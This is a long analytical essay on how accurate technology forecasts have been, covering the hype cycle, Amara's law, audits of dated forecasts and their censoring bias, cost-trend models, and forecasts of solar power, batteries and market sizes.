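The best-known version of the opinion story is the hype cycle, which Gartner analyst Jackie Fenn introduced in 1995. A technology sets off a burst of publicity, climbs to a "peak of inflated expectations", falls into a "trough of disillusionment", and then rises more slowly to a plateau where mainstream users adopt it. *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact* (2014) explains the shape as the sum of two curves, a bell-shaped one for early expectations and an S-shaped one for the technology's maturity. According to *Semantic Web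 and Software Agents* (2025), how expectations and maturity affect each other is still only sketchily described.

The height of the hype cycle adds excitement to maturity. It is neither a forecast nor an effect, so nobody can calculate a magnitude error from it. The cycle also doesn't imply the second half of Amara's law. The plateau is usually drawn lower than the peak, so a technology could follow the whole cycle, exceed only the expectations of people who had given up on it, and never do as much as people expected at the peak.

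The evidence that technologies follow the cycle is weak. *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact* reports that researchers have tried to measure hype through news coverage, publication counts and web searches, but have had little success verifying the model. More than ten years later, *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) still finds few systematic tests using real-time data, and argues that measures such as web traffic often miss what people expected at the time.

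The Economist traced breakthrough technologies over time and reported in August 2024 that perhaps a fifth went from excitement through despondency to widespread adoption. Many others spread without this swing. It estimated that six in ten of the technologies that fell out of favor never recovered, so an investor who took disillusionment as a sign that success was near would be wrong more often than right.

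Models show only that the pattern could arise. *Modeling Hype* simulates how expectations, media attention, adoption and technical progress affect one another, and in preliminary runs expectations overshoot much as in the hype cycle. *Opinion formation dynamics* (2018) models only the human part, showing how unmet expectations can lead a whole group to lose faith quickly. *Mirage of maturity* (Akiyama, Long and Yoshida, 2026) argues that social dynamics could produce even the recovery after the trough without any change in the technology. If so, renewed enthusiasm is weak evidence that the technology's effects are growing.

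### Proposed causes

The economist Shane Greenstein proposes a cause for each half of the law in Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026). In the short run, forecasters overlook friction. A technology that is clearly better in isolation still has to get through purchasing departments, compatibility checks, staff training and resistance from people with settled routines. VideaHealth, whose software finds cavities in X-rays, won over dentists only after it learned what they wanted. They liked coloured overlays to show patients, because the patients then agreed to have the cavity filled.

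Greenstein argues that forecasters miss the long-run changes that accumulate once people overcome the friction. MP3 files made it practical to send music over the internet, but at first there were no suitable licences or payment systems, and the music industry fought the file-sharing service Napster while its revenues fell. An observer then could reasonably have concluded that people had exaggerated the technology's importance. Over the next two decades, firms added legal downloads, subscriptions, smartphones and streaming, which together changed how people make, sell and find music. Greenstein expects large language models to follow the same course, with their main effects coming from how firms reorganise around them.

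Friction and accumulation together would produce the first of the two crossings, with a delay and a higher ceiling. If friction is part of the cause, effects should arrive later relative to their forecasts than capabilities do, since a system can pass a test without having customers. Auditors can check this. The Go guess fits, because it was about capability and the win came earlier than predicted, but one case is weak evidence. Friction also resembles the planning fallacy, people's habit of underestimating how long their own projects will take.

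The accumulation half is harder to accept as a general rule. Greenstein says that nobody could have foreseen the later uses, but an unforeseeable effect can be small. A forecaster who adds up the uses they can imagine will leave out others, which pushes the total too low, and include some that fail, which pushes it too high. Greenstein doesn't show which error is larger, and his cases don't settle it because none starts from a numerical forecast.

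Greenstein thinks both errors happen because technologists look at the technology and neglect the economy around it. If so, a forecaster who is badly wrong about the delay is probably also badly wrong about the size of the eventual effect, and estimating the two corrections independently would miss this connection.

Another explanation is that people underestimate compound growth. In *Future Hype*, Seidensticker compares Intel's first microprocessor, which carried out 60,000 instructions per second in 1971, with its 1995 Pentium Pro, which carried out 300 million. That 5,000-fold gain amounts to doubling about every two years. Someone who saw the first doubling and expected the same absolute gain every two years would have forecast 780,000 for 1995, almost 400 times too low.

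But this mistake produces only half of Amara's law, because it never makes a forecast too high. A curve of compound growth bends upwards, so a straight line that starts at its current level and slope stays below it. With 30% annual growth from a level of 1, a forecaster who extended the first year's gain would expect 2.5 in year 5, when the actual figure is 3.7, and 5.5 in year 15, when it is 51. The straight line in the table crossed the actual curve only because the forecaster also began with a slope more than three times too steep. Lecture notes from Masaryk University give a separate cause for each error, which in effect concedes the point. They attribute the long-run error to people's linear view of the future, and the short-run error to essential details that people leave out.

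People can underestimate growth even when they expect it to accelerate. Cotra forecast that the longest task time horizon would increase far more in 2026 than in all earlier years combined, and her forecast still seems to have been too low.

Compound growth also has to last, and Seidensticker lists technologies for which it didn't. Airliners stopped getting faster when airlines found that supersonic travel made no business sense, record skyscraper heights rose quickly until the 1930s but only moderately afterwards, and crewed space exploration halted after the Moon landings. Forecasters who extended those trends overestimated long-run progress. Luu, who graded the predictions of well-known futurists, found that *Future Shock* author Alvin Toffler often singled out a trend as important just when it was about to stop. Toffler relied on exponential progress continuing, so the usual advice to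 take compound growth seriously would have made his forecasts worse.

Promoters' incentives are a third possible explanation. *How media hype affects our physics teaching* (2023) observes that researchers often drive hype to attract funders' attention. Companies looking for investors have a similar motive. These incentives explain why short-term forecasts would be too high, but not why long-term ones would be too low, since a promoter gains by promising a large effect as well as a quick one. If incentives were the main cause, promoters' forecasts should be too high at every horizon, and higher than forecasts by people with nothing to sell. Some people with a stake in a technology still underestimate it, such as Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone and whose guess about Go programs was far too cautious.

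The law could also seem true when forecasters have no long-run bias, because people choose their examples from technologies that succeeded. Suppose forecasters expect each of ten inventions to reach a size of 100. Eight reach 25 and two reach 400, so the average is 100, as forecast. If later writers remember only the two successes, the forecasts will seem four times too low. Ridley's historical cases, which include electricity, steam locomotives and the internet, are all technologies that became enormous. Seidensticker likewise says people can sustain a belief in exponential progress only by picking the right examples and ignoring the rest.

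### What would refute the law

A fair test of the law would have to choose forecasts by the date they were made and include those about technologies that later failed. It would also have to define the short run and the long run in advance. A forecast that is too high after eight years supports the law on Ridley's horizons, where eight years is the short run, but contradicts it on Licklider's, where eight years is the long run. The 1999 forecast of computing's electricity use was far too high at ten years, which Gates counts as the long run, so it contradicts the law on his horizons.

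Ideally, each forecaster would give both a short-range and a long-range forecast. If different people supply the two, the averages could match Amara's law even though no individual forecaster overestimates the short run and underestimates the long run. For example, enthusiastic companies might make most of the one-year forecasts and cautious government agencies most of the twenty-year ones.

Amara said only that we "tend to" err in this way, so a few exceptions wouldn't refute him. The law would fail unless most forecasts were too high in the short run and most were too low in the long run. Forecasts that were too high in both would contradict only the second half of the law, but correcting them would mean lowering the long-run forecasts, whereas Amara's law implies raising them.

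A defender of the law can always reply that the long run hasn't arrived, so the test also needs a final date. Ridley supplies one for self-driving vehicles. After AlphaGo's victories, he predicted that in ten years there would be many reports that the technology had fallen short of the forecasts, and that ten years after that, autonomous vehicles would be everywhere and the pessimism would look foolish. If they are still rare in the late 2030s, his version of the law will have failed in a case he chose.

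## Whether predicted events arrive late

Nobody can score Ridley's prediction about self-driving vehicles until the late 2030s, but auditors have already checked hundreds of older forecasts that gave dates. Mullins's audit is the most useful for timing because it records how many years early or late events came. Mullins concluded that long-range forecasters are as likely to expect an event too late as too soon. If so, there is no general reason to add years to a forecast date. But Mullins could calculate an error only for events that had happened by the time of the audit, and 44% of the forecasts in the sample had not come true.

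The analysts knew the outcomes of 435 forecasts and dropped 12 with errors of more than 23 years, leaving 423. The audit counted a forecast as successful if its error was no more than 30% of the forecast horizon, and 36% of the 423 met that standard. Mullins estimated that random guesses would have succeeded 21% of the time.

Results varied by forecasting method. Quantitative trend analysis extends a series of measurements into the future, while qualitative trend analysis relies on specialists' views of where a field is heading. Other forecasters run computer models or write scenarios of plausible futures. Expert sourcing means collecting experts' opinions, and nearly all the expert-sourced forecasts in this sample came from the 1964 RAND study. The table gives errors only for forecasts that eventually came true, and a positive error means the event came later than forecast.

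| Method | Forecasts | Came true by the audit | Mean timing error (years) | Median timing error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 78 | 52 | +0.6 | +1.75 |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 36 | 25 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Models | 107 | 63 | −1.4 | 0 |
| Scenarios and gaming | 128 | 64 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Expert sourcing | 58 | 19 | −6.3 | −6 |

The errors showed no trend with the forecast horizon either. The success rate was 34% for ten-year forecasts, 33% for 11 to 20 years and 37% for longer ones. The allowed error grows with the horizon, so these similar rates don't mean that distant events are as easy to date as near ones. Mullins also looked for a formula that would predict the error from method, subject and horizon, but would have accepted only one that explained at least 80% of the variation. None did, but a weaker pattern that was still useful would also have failed this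 test.

An earlier audit on which Mullins worked, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), also found that forecasters overestimated the time an event would take as often as they underestimated it. Of the nine forecast attributes tested, only method and horizon had a significant effect on accuracy. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, report that about 38% of the forecasts in that audit for the next ten years succeeded, but only 14% of the longer ones.

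That 14% is far below the 37% that Mullins reports for long-range technology forecasts under the same 30% rule. The choice of documents may explain the gap. In Mullins's sample, 68% of the forecasts in NASA's *Outlook for Space* succeeded, compared with 16% of those in the RAND study.

### Quantities counted as dates

Only 128 of the 435 forecasts with known outcomes were about technology. Another 135 were about population and 91 about the economy, and many of these predicted an amount in a given year. The analysts converted these predictions into dates by finding the year when the amount first reached the forecast level. Luke Muehlhauser, who commissioned the audit for Open Philanthropy, objects that this often produces odd results.

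One of his examples is a 1978 forecast that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would have jobs in 1990. The share reached 55% in 1985 and 58.5% in 1990. The analysts marked the forecast as a failure because the event came five years early, although the magnitude error was only +0.06. The timing error was large because the share was rising slowly.

Other forecasters predicted that something would stay the same. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, calls Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's *The Year 2000* (1967) one of the most famous products of professional futurism. Kahn and Wiener expected 58% of the world's people to be Asian in 2000, roughly the same share as when they wrote. The analysts gave this forecast a timing error of zero. They also gave zero to many other forecasts that predicted no change or described a whole period, so the zero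 medians in the table come partly from forecasts with no date to get wrong. Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from the audit.

The experts' mean error of −6.3 years has a similar weakness. The RAND panel described the world as it would be in 1984, but the analysts assumed each part of the description would first happen around then. For example, the panel expected a universal satellite relay system to be improving worldwide communication in 1984. The satellite organisation INTELSAT achieved global coverage in 1969, so the analysts recorded an error of −15 years. But the panel's description was correct, since such a system existed in 1984.

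The panel also expected "personality-control drugs" to be in widespread use by 1984. The analysts dated the drugs' arrival to 1961, when France registered lithium as a treatment, three years before the panel made its forecast. This one error of −23 years moves the mean error for the experts' 19 fulfilled forecasts from −5.3 to −6.3 years. The numbers therefore don't show that expert panels are too cautious.

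The same problem affects the 12 forecasts that the analysts dropped. Nine of those events came early and three late, but five of the nine happened before anyone forecast them. A future event can't come early by more than the forecast horizon. When an auditor finds a larger early error, the most likely explanation is that the forecaster meant something else.

### Forecasts that had not come true

Summed across methods, Mullins's figures show that 236 of 423 forecasts came true. The audit doesn't give a timing error for the other 187. This gap is largest for the experts' forecasts. The analysts knew the outcome of 61, dropped three as outliers, and had timing errors for only 19 of the remaining 58.

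The panel's unfulfilled forecasts included a permanent Moon base and crewed flights past Mars and Venus by 1984, and fusion power, people on Mars and mining on the Moon by 2000. All were at least 17 years overdue when the analysts checked, but the mean of −6.3 years excludes them.

This is censoring, and it can reverse the sign of the mean timing error. Suppose forecasters predict ten events for year 20 and an auditor checks in year 30. Five have happened, with timing errors of −10, −5, −2, 0 and +2 years. Their mean is −3 years, so the forecasters look too cautious. But the other five events are already ten years late. Even if all five happened the day after the audit, the mean for all ten would be +3.5 years, and any further delay would raise it. The audit's mean is biased because it leaves out only events that are at least ten years late.

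Mullins's result is just as easy to reverse. The 236 errors add up to about −231 years, a mean of −1 year. If the 187 unfulfilled forecasts were overdue by more than about 15 months on average, the mean for all 423 would be positive. Most of those 187 were due by 2000 and were still unfulfilled when the analysts checked them between 2014 and 2018. Counting each as ten years late would raise the overall mean to +3.9 years and the experts' mean from −6.3 to +4.7 years.

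These new means are not good estimates of how late events come, because many of the unfulfilled forecasts were about economic quantities. One forecast was that Latin American output would grow by at least 5.4% a year from 1980 to 2000, but it grew by about 2.3%. That forecast was too high, and calling it late would add no information. The calculation does show that Mullins found a balance between early and late only because the unfulfilled forecasts were missing.

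Some of the missing timing errors can now be measured. The RAND panel expected that by 2000 doctors would be able to correct hereditary defects through molecular engineering. The analysts found no approved treatment as of 2018, so they recorded no timing error. Britain approved a gene-editing treatment for sickle cell disease in November 2023. If that treatment counts as fulfilling the forecast, the error is +23 years.

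Experts at TechCast, a long-running forecasting project led by William Halal, forecast the year when a technology will reach 30% adoption in industrialised countries, which is an effect rather than a capability. Kott and Perconti give the project's average errors at a ten-year horizon as +3/−1 years. The plus sign probably means late, in which case adoption tended to come somewhat later than forecast. The true delay would be longer if the average leaves out technologies that haven't yet reached 30%.

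### Using the unfulfilled forecasts

Medical researchers face the same difficulty when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. They use survival analysis, which draws on the partial information in each incomplete case. Applied to forecasts, it estimates the share still unfulfilled after each length of delay. A forecast that is two years overdue counts as unfulfilled for those two years and then leaves the calculation, so the auditor doesn't have to invent a fulfillment date for it.

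Suppose five forecasts pass their due dates unfulfilled. One comes true a year late and another four years late. At the time of the audit, the other three are still unfulfilled, one of them two years overdue and the other two ten years overdue. One year after the due date, four-fifths of the forecasts are still open. The forecast that is only two years overdue can't be counted at four years, so three remain. One of those comes true, which leaves two-thirds of them open. The estimated share still open after four years is therefore 4/5 × 2/3, or 53%. An auditor who used only the two fulfilled forecasts would have concluded that all late forecasts come true within four years of their due dates.

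The method works only if forecasts followed for a short time resemble those followed for longer. If an auditor pooled space forecasts from the 1960s with software forecasts from the 2020s, the long delays would all come from spaceflight, and the software forecasts would seem likely to share them. The method can give a median delay once half the forecasts have come true, but it can't give a mean while some are still open unless the auditor assumes how long those will take.

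Delays are harder to summarize when some predicted events never happen, because the share of forecasts still open levels off above zero. If it levels off at 60%, most of the events never happen, so there is no median delay and the mean delay is infinite. A cure model, a version of survival analysis named after patients whose disease never returns, estimates the share of events that will never happen separately from the delays of the rest.

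A cure model needs a record long enough to show the share of fulfilled forecasts levelling off. In a shorter record, a large share of forecasts still unfulfilled could mean that the events are long delayed or that many will never happen, just as low early adoption could mean a late midpoint or a low ceiling. In 1964 the RAND panel expected a universal language to evolve by 2000. Automatic translation has since removed much of the need for one, so it may never come, but no calculation can rule out that it is just late. Adding thirty years to the forecast date would help only if it is late.

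### Audits with a deadline

Some auditors avoid censoring by asking only whether a predicted event had happened by a certain date. This method correctly counts an unfulfilled forecast as a failure. But it treats an event that came twenty years early the same as one that came just in time, so it can show that many predicted events came late without showing whether the forecasters were too optimistic on average.

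In a 2002 audit, Richard Albright had eight reviewers judge 100 technical innovations that Kahn and Wiener had listed in 1967 as very likely by the end of the century. Fewer than half had arrived, so Kahn and Wiener had clearly expected too much by 2000. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications were correct, compared with less than about 50% in other fields. Albright suggested that computing did better because its costs were already falling steadily in 1967 and its capabilities were rising, which gave forecasters a trend to extend.

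Kott and Perconti, of the US Army Research Laboratory, found higher accuracy for forecasts of military technology. They took 81 statements about the year 2020 from works published between 1991 and 2000, including a magazine article and a novel. Ten senior army scientists judged the statements using published information. They rated a statement entirely true if anyone in the world had tested and qualified such a system, offered it for sale, or put it to at least experimental use.

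The statements averaged 0.76 on a scale from 0 (untrue) to 1 (entirely true). Those about sensing, command and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. The scientists gave these scores by 2018, so a few of the failed statements may still have come true before the deadline.

This is good evidence against the idea that most military technologies arrive late, but it covers only capability. A forecast could count as true even if no army adopted the system. Kott and Perconti chose this standard because adoption depends on wars and politics as well as technology. Some forecasts in the sample also contradict each other. One author expected an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft and another expected none on any ground or air platform, so one of the two was almost certain to be right. If many of the systems existed by 2005, the forecasters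 were too cautious about them, and the scores wouldn't show it.

Forecasts about cultured meat, which is grown from animal cells, did much worse. In 2021, Neil Dullaghan of the research group Rethink Priorities collected 273 predictions, mostly from companies developing the product. Of the 84 whose dates had passed, 75 were too optimistic.

Even this record overstates the lateness somewhat, because the boldest predictions come due first. If one firm says in 2015 that its meat will be on sale in 2018 and another says 2030, an auditor in 2021 can score only the first. The predictions also came from a small industry whose firms read one another's announcements, so their errors aren't independent. Still, 75 failures out of 84 is far more than we would expect from the other audits.

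### Scientific advances that had already happened

An audit that leaves out unfulfilled forecasts can make even an unbiased forecaster look too cautious. This limits what a recent study of AI models as forecasters can show. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked six models to date scientific advances that became public after the models' training data ended. The advances came from leading journals, popular AI papers and the leaderboards of AI tests.

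All six models gave dates that were too late on average. The median gap ranged from four months for LLaMA 3.3 to 26 months for GPT-4o. Wu and colleagues subtract the actual date from the predicted one. The convention here is the reverse, so these gaps are timing errors of −4 and −26 months. They conclude that the models are too conservative about time and warn that relying on them could delay investment in fast-moving fields.

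However, every advance in the test had happened by March 2026. GPT-5.4's training data ended in August 2025, so the correct answer to each question fell within the next seven months. The model's predictions could be at most a few months too early, but any number of years too late.

An unbiased forecaster would fail this test too. Suppose each of 100 advances is equally likely to arrive at any time from the start of 2024 to the end of 2033. A forecaster who knows this predicts the start of 2029, the middle of the period, for each of them. About 20 will have arrived by the end of 2025, on average at the start of that year. If the test includes only those 20, the forecaster's dates will seem four years too late, although the dates for all 100 are right on average.

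The questions were also very narrow, because they came from the abstracts of finished papers. One asked when researchers would find two compounds that act on an opioid receptor in a particular way and, in mice, strengthen morphine and fentanyl without worsening certain side effects. GPT-5.4 predicted November 2029, but the result appeared in December 2025. Many results that specific never appear, so a distant date is reasonable for a forecaster who doesn't know the paper exists.

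LLaMA 3.3 had the smallest errors, but that doesn't make it the best forecaster, because in a test without late arrivals, a model gains by guessing early dates. Giving the average date of the advances scored better than any of the models, but nobody could have known that average beforehand.

Wu and colleagues also compared people with GPT-4o on 100 advances in AI, giving both the same background information. The people dated the advances more accurately, scoring 0.65 against GPT-4o's 0.54 on a scale where 1 means the exact month. This comparison is fairer because both faced the same selected events, but it still can't show whether either would predict dates that are too late on a full list of possible advances. Wu and colleagues have also written questions about events that hadn't happened when they asked. If they eventually score all of these questions, including those about events that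 never happen, they will have a much better test of whether AI models expect progress too late.

### Missing forecasters and vague forecasts

Auditors can check only the dates that people publish. Someone who expects a technology to take fifty years, or never to arrive, has little reason to publish a date. The futures researcher Anders Sandberg has pointed to these missing forecasts as a source of bias. Suppose ten experts expect a device after 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50 years, and it arrives after 27.5 years, the average of their forecasts. If only the four who expected it within 20 years publish their dates, the published forecasts will be 15 years too early on average.

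Missing pessimists make events look late, and leaving out unfulfilled forecasts makes them look early, but an auditor can't assume that the two biases cancel out. Whether the missing pessimists matter also depends on which forecast is being corrected. A new announcement by an enthusiast probably went through the same selection as the old ones, so their delays are a fair guide to how late it will be. A survey that every expert has to answer includes the pessimists, so adding the same delay would make its forecast too late.

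Forecasters also miss some technologies altogether. Kott and Perconti counted predicted technologies that failed to appear, but not technologies that appeared without anyone predicting them, which they consider a serious limitation. Someone who describes the weapons of 2020 and leaves out an important one has in effect expected it to arrive after 2020. Counting such omissions would therefore add to the events that came sooner than expected.

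Vague wording also causes trouble, because the auditor has to decide what counts. The RAND panel forecast that by 2000 regional weather control would be past the experimental stage and armies would be able to manipulate the weather. The analysts dated the first to 1971, 29 years early, because a rain-making programme was running in Texas by then, even though scientists still dispute whether such programmes work. They judged the second unfulfilled as of 2016, because nobody had conclusive evidence that people could manipulate the weather at all. If the analysts had applied the same standard of proof to both forecasts, they would have judged both early or both late.

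The analysts also reached no verdict on 326 of their 761 forecasts, partly for lack of information. Reports that something happened are usually easier to find than proof that it never did. If that was true here, failed forecasts are more common among the 326 than among the scored ones, and the audit understates lateness for a second reason.

### Where lateness is most likely

The best evidence that predicted events arrive late comes from companies' forecasts of their own products. In cultured meat, 75 of 84 predictions failed. That is only one industry, but the failures are too many to be explained by the order in which predictions come due. The firms needed investors, which gave them a reason to promise early dates. They were also planning their own work, so they were prone to the planning fallacy.

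Expert panels have a poor record on spaceflight, energy and other large physical systems. Most of the RAND panel's space forecasts were still unfulfilled half a century later, and Kahn and Wiener did worst outside computing. These forecasts may have failed because governments stopped paying for the work. The last astronauts left the Moon in 1972, and a later date would not have fixed the panel's forecast of a Moon base in 1984. For forecasts like these, lowering the probability that the event happens at all may be a better correction than predicting a later date.

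The evidence for computing and communications is mixed. Albright, Kott and Perconti, and Fye and colleagues all found forecasts in these or closely related fields more accurate than others, which suggests that long delays are less common there. The RAND panel expected automated libraries in 1984, but the analysts found networks of that kind in 1971. The panel did worse on machines that do intellectual work. It expected automatic translation to help worldwide communication by 1984, but the analysts dated this to 2009, when Google Translate passed 40 languages. It also expected "high-IQ machines" by 2000, and as of 2018 the analysts had found none that fitted the forecast. These few cases from one panel can't establish a pattern, but there is a longer record of AI forecasts.

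Forecasters who extended measured trends succeeded 49% of the time, more often than any other large group in Mullins's audit, although the computer models had slightly smaller errors on average. The median error of the trend forecasts was 1.75 years late, while no other large group had a late median. A third of the trend forecasts were still unfulfilled, so the true median is probably even later. But many of the trend forecasts were about city size, where an unfulfilled forecast usually means that the city grew less than expected.

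A buyer therefore has good reason to expect a start-up's launch to come later than announced, although none of these audits reliably estimates how much later. For a forecast based on a steady trend, the evidence supports adding at most a little time to the predicted date.

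## Whether effects turn out larger than predicted

Forecasters who extended measured trends did comparatively well on dates, and researchers have tested the same method far more thoroughly on magnitudes. Most of the tests use the cost of making one unit of a product. Unit cost isn't itself an effect, but good records of it go back decades. A negative magnitude error here means the product turned out cheaper to make than forecast.

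In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) collected 10 to 39 years of cost and production records for each of 62 technologies, from beer to transistors. They tested forecasting formulas by hindcasting, which means giving a formula only the data up to some past year and comparing its forecasts with what happened afterwards. This produced 37,745 forecast errors.

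Two of the formulas performed almost equally well. Under Moore's law, in the general form they used, cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, while under Wright's law it falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. The two laws predict the same path when production grows at a steady rate, as it usually did. If production suddenly sped up, only Wright's law would predict that costs fall faster.

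Errors grew steadily with the forecast horizon. By the formula Nagy and colleagues fitted, a typical forecast was wrong by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and almost 3 after twenty. They forecast that electricity from household solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. But they analysed only the size of the errors, not their direction, so their results can't show whether costs usually came out above or below the forecasts.

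### A random walk in cost

Farmer and Lafond did look at direction. In their model, y is the natural logarithm of a technology's cost. Each year y changes by a steady amount μ, called the drift, plus a random shock:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + shock(t)

If a technology's cost follows a random walk with drift, shocks are permanent, so an unexpectedly cheap year lowers the expected cost in every later year. The drift is negative for a technology that is getting cheaper.

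To forecast h years ahead, the forecaster averages the yearly changes over the last N years and adds h times that average to today's y. The magnitude error has two sources. The forecaster may have misjudged the drift, and that mistake grows in proportion to the horizon. The shocks also add up, but they partly cancel, so their typical total grows only with the square root of the horizon. If s is the standard deviation of the shocks, meaning their typical size in one year, the expected squared error is

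s² × (h + h²/N)

The first term comes from the shocks and the second from the misjudged drift. The second is larger when the forecast horizon is longer than the N years of data.

For solar modules, Farmer and Lafond had 33 yearly changes, with a drift of −0.10 and shocks of about 0.15. The formula gives a typical error of 0.15 after one year and 0.54 after ten. Real errors were larger because a good or bad year tends to be followed by another like it. Allowing for that raises the ten-year figure to 0.73, or a factor of about two in either direction. The central forecast has modules costing 37% of their starting price after ten years, though anything from 18% to 76% would be unsurprising. On the same basis, Farmer and Lafond put the chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%.

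They then tested the method on 53 technologies, using only five yearly changes for each forecast. In 6,391 hindcasts of up to 20 years, the spread of the errors closely matched the model. They detected no bias at horizons up to 11 years. At longer horizons, costs tended to be somewhat higher than forecast, although few technologies had records long enough for this test. If anything, then, the trend forecasts slightly overestimated long-run progress, the opposite of what Amara's law implies.

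Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks, nearly in proportion. On Farmer and Lafond's fitted line, a technology with a drift of −0.10 has yearly shocks of about 0.10, and one with a drift of −0.50 has yearly shocks of about 0.40. Each shock equals a little less than a year of progress, so fast-moving fields have much larger magnitude errors but not larger timing errors.

These tests cover only technologies that lasted long enough to leave a record. Farmer and Lafond also dropped 13 of their original 66 technologies, including nuclear power, because the costs showed no clear fall. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2021) reports that the costs of the vast majority of technologies stay roughly constant after inflation. The hindcasts are good evidence that an established fall in cost tends to continue, but they can't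 show whether a new technology will start getting cheaper.

### Solar power and batteries

Energy modellers mostly didn't extend the trend, and their forecasts for solar power were much worse. They often use integrated assessment models, which represent the economy, the energy system and the climate together. Way and colleagues examined 2,905 projections from such models for how fast the cost of solar installations would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections averaged 2.6% a year, and none reached 6%. The actual fall was 15% a year. By 2020, solar installations cost about a quarter of what the average projection implied, a magnitude error of −1.36.

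Many of the 2,905 projections came from the same models, so their errors are not independent. One shared error was assuming a floor cost, a level below which the cost can never fall. Actual costs repeatedly fell below these floors. Way and colleagues know of no good evidence for floor costs and leave them out of their own model.

Experts did no better when researchers asked them directly. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tested forecasts from experts and trend models against the actual 2019 costs of six energy technologies. Both methods predicted costs that were too high for most of the technologies. The trend models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. The models' medians were also closer for five of the six technologies, according to CMCC's *Recent technology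 cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, which quotes the researchers.

This seems to conflict with the hindcasts, in which trend models had no bias at similar horizons. Meng and colleagues suggest that policies and market changes across the whole energy sector made costs fall faster than before. If so, the six errors largely share a cause and are closer to one independent observation than to six. The researchers also warn that the technologies are correlated and that the study covers one particular period, so the study is weak evidence that other technologies will improve faster than their trends predict.

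Battery prices also fell faster than expected. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* cites a database of 1,100 expert forecasts about electric trucks. A curve fitted to those forecasts puts battery packs at about $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050, but the market reached that price in 2024. The individual forecasts varied widely, so some were much closer than the curve.

Experts may be more useful if they instead rate how complex a technology's design is and how much customising it needs. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method that uses data on older technologies to turn these ratings into a rate of cost decline. When researchers checked the method against solar and wind power, the projected cost ranges overlapped the actual costs by 83 to 100%.

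Forecasts of global solar capacity were also far too low. In 2010 the International Energy Agency predicted that the world would have 294 gigawatts (GW) in 2030, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Solar Power*. The world passed that level more than a decade early, and in 2024 alone it added 553 GW, according to PV Tech's *World adds 553GW of solar capacity in 2024 as energy demand grows*. The agency had kept assuming that yearly installations would level off.

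The agency's long-range scenarios assume particular policies, and governments may have done more for solar than a scenario allowed. This can't fully explain the low forecasts, because forecasters with other motives made the same mistake. Carbon Brief's *Why solar keeps being underestimated* shows that even Greenpeace, which campaigns for renewable energy, expected too little. Firms that sell market forecasts did too. PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* reports that in 2019 Wood Mackenzie expected yearly installations to top out at 120 to 125 GW through 2024. Actual installations in 2024 were more than four times as high, a magnitude error of about +1.5 over only five years.

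The IEA's projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, but its projections of solar power were much too low. Lopez, Keiner and Breyer report this in pv magazine, based on their audit of every *World Energy Outlook*, the agency's main annual report, from 1993 to 2022. Total demand grows slowly, which leaves far less room for error in forecasting its size. Even the agency's 2022 net-zero emissions scenario had yearly solar installations peaking at 657 GW in 2040. Installations passed 600 GW in 2025, according to PV Tech's *Global solar PV additions exceed 600GW in 2025, says IEA*.

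The agency has since become more cautious. In October 2025 it cut its forecast for growth in all renewable power by 2030 from 5,500 GW to 4,600 GW, mainly because the United States was ending tax incentives early (RTÉ, *IEA trims renewables outlook as US policy shifts*). It expected about 3,600 GW of new solar between 2025 and 2030 (pv magazine, *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth*, 2025). A year later it forecast the same amount for 2026 to 2031 (Touriño Jacobo, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*, 2026). If each period includes its first and last years, both forecasts average 600 GW a year, so the agency again expects installations to stay near their current level.

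This time it could be right. China installed nearly 370 GW of the 2025 total, and developers there hurried to finish projects before less certain pricing rules took effect. Total renewable additions dipped in 2026, according to Industrial Info Resources' *Global Renewable Electric Capacity Additions Dip in 2026*, though forecasters expect a recovery.

Extending solar's growth rate would have produced the opposite error. Farmer and Lafond noted that if solar energy kept growing by 42.5% a year, it would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. In the IEA's net-zero scenario, 15,500 GW of panels supply 18% of primary energy in 2050. At that ratio, 20% would take about 17,000 GW. The world adds about 600 GW a year, so it cannot reach even half of that by 2027. Farmer and Lafond offered the figure only for perspective and warned that production departs from a steady trend more often than cost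 does.

### Market sizes

Solar power had already been getting cheaper for decades when these forecasters underestimated it. People who pick out promising technologies at an earlier stage tend to expect too much of them. MIT's magazine *Technology Review* regularly lists ten technologies it expects to profoundly change the economy and daily life soon. Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, looked up the sales of the 40 technologies on the 2001, 2003, 2004 and 2005 lists.

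| Yearly sales, mostly in 2015 | Technologies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Over $100 billion | 1 | Data mining |
| $10–50 billion | 3 | Biometrics |
| $5–10 billion | 2 | Microphotonics |
| $1–5 billion | 6 | Natural language processing |
| $100 million to $1 billion | 7 | Flexible transistors |
| Under $100 million | 14 | Nanowires |
| Too vague to score | 7 | Universal translation |

The magazine gave no sales figures, so the magnitude error can't be calculated exactly. Funk treats $10 billion a year as a large market, and only four of the 33 technologies he could score reached it. Another 21 sold less than $1 billion, which would be a magnitude error of −2.3 or worse measured against $10 billion. Some of his choices were generous. He scored "data mining" by the sales of "big data" and "power grid control" by those of "smart grids", which may both cover more products than the original terms.

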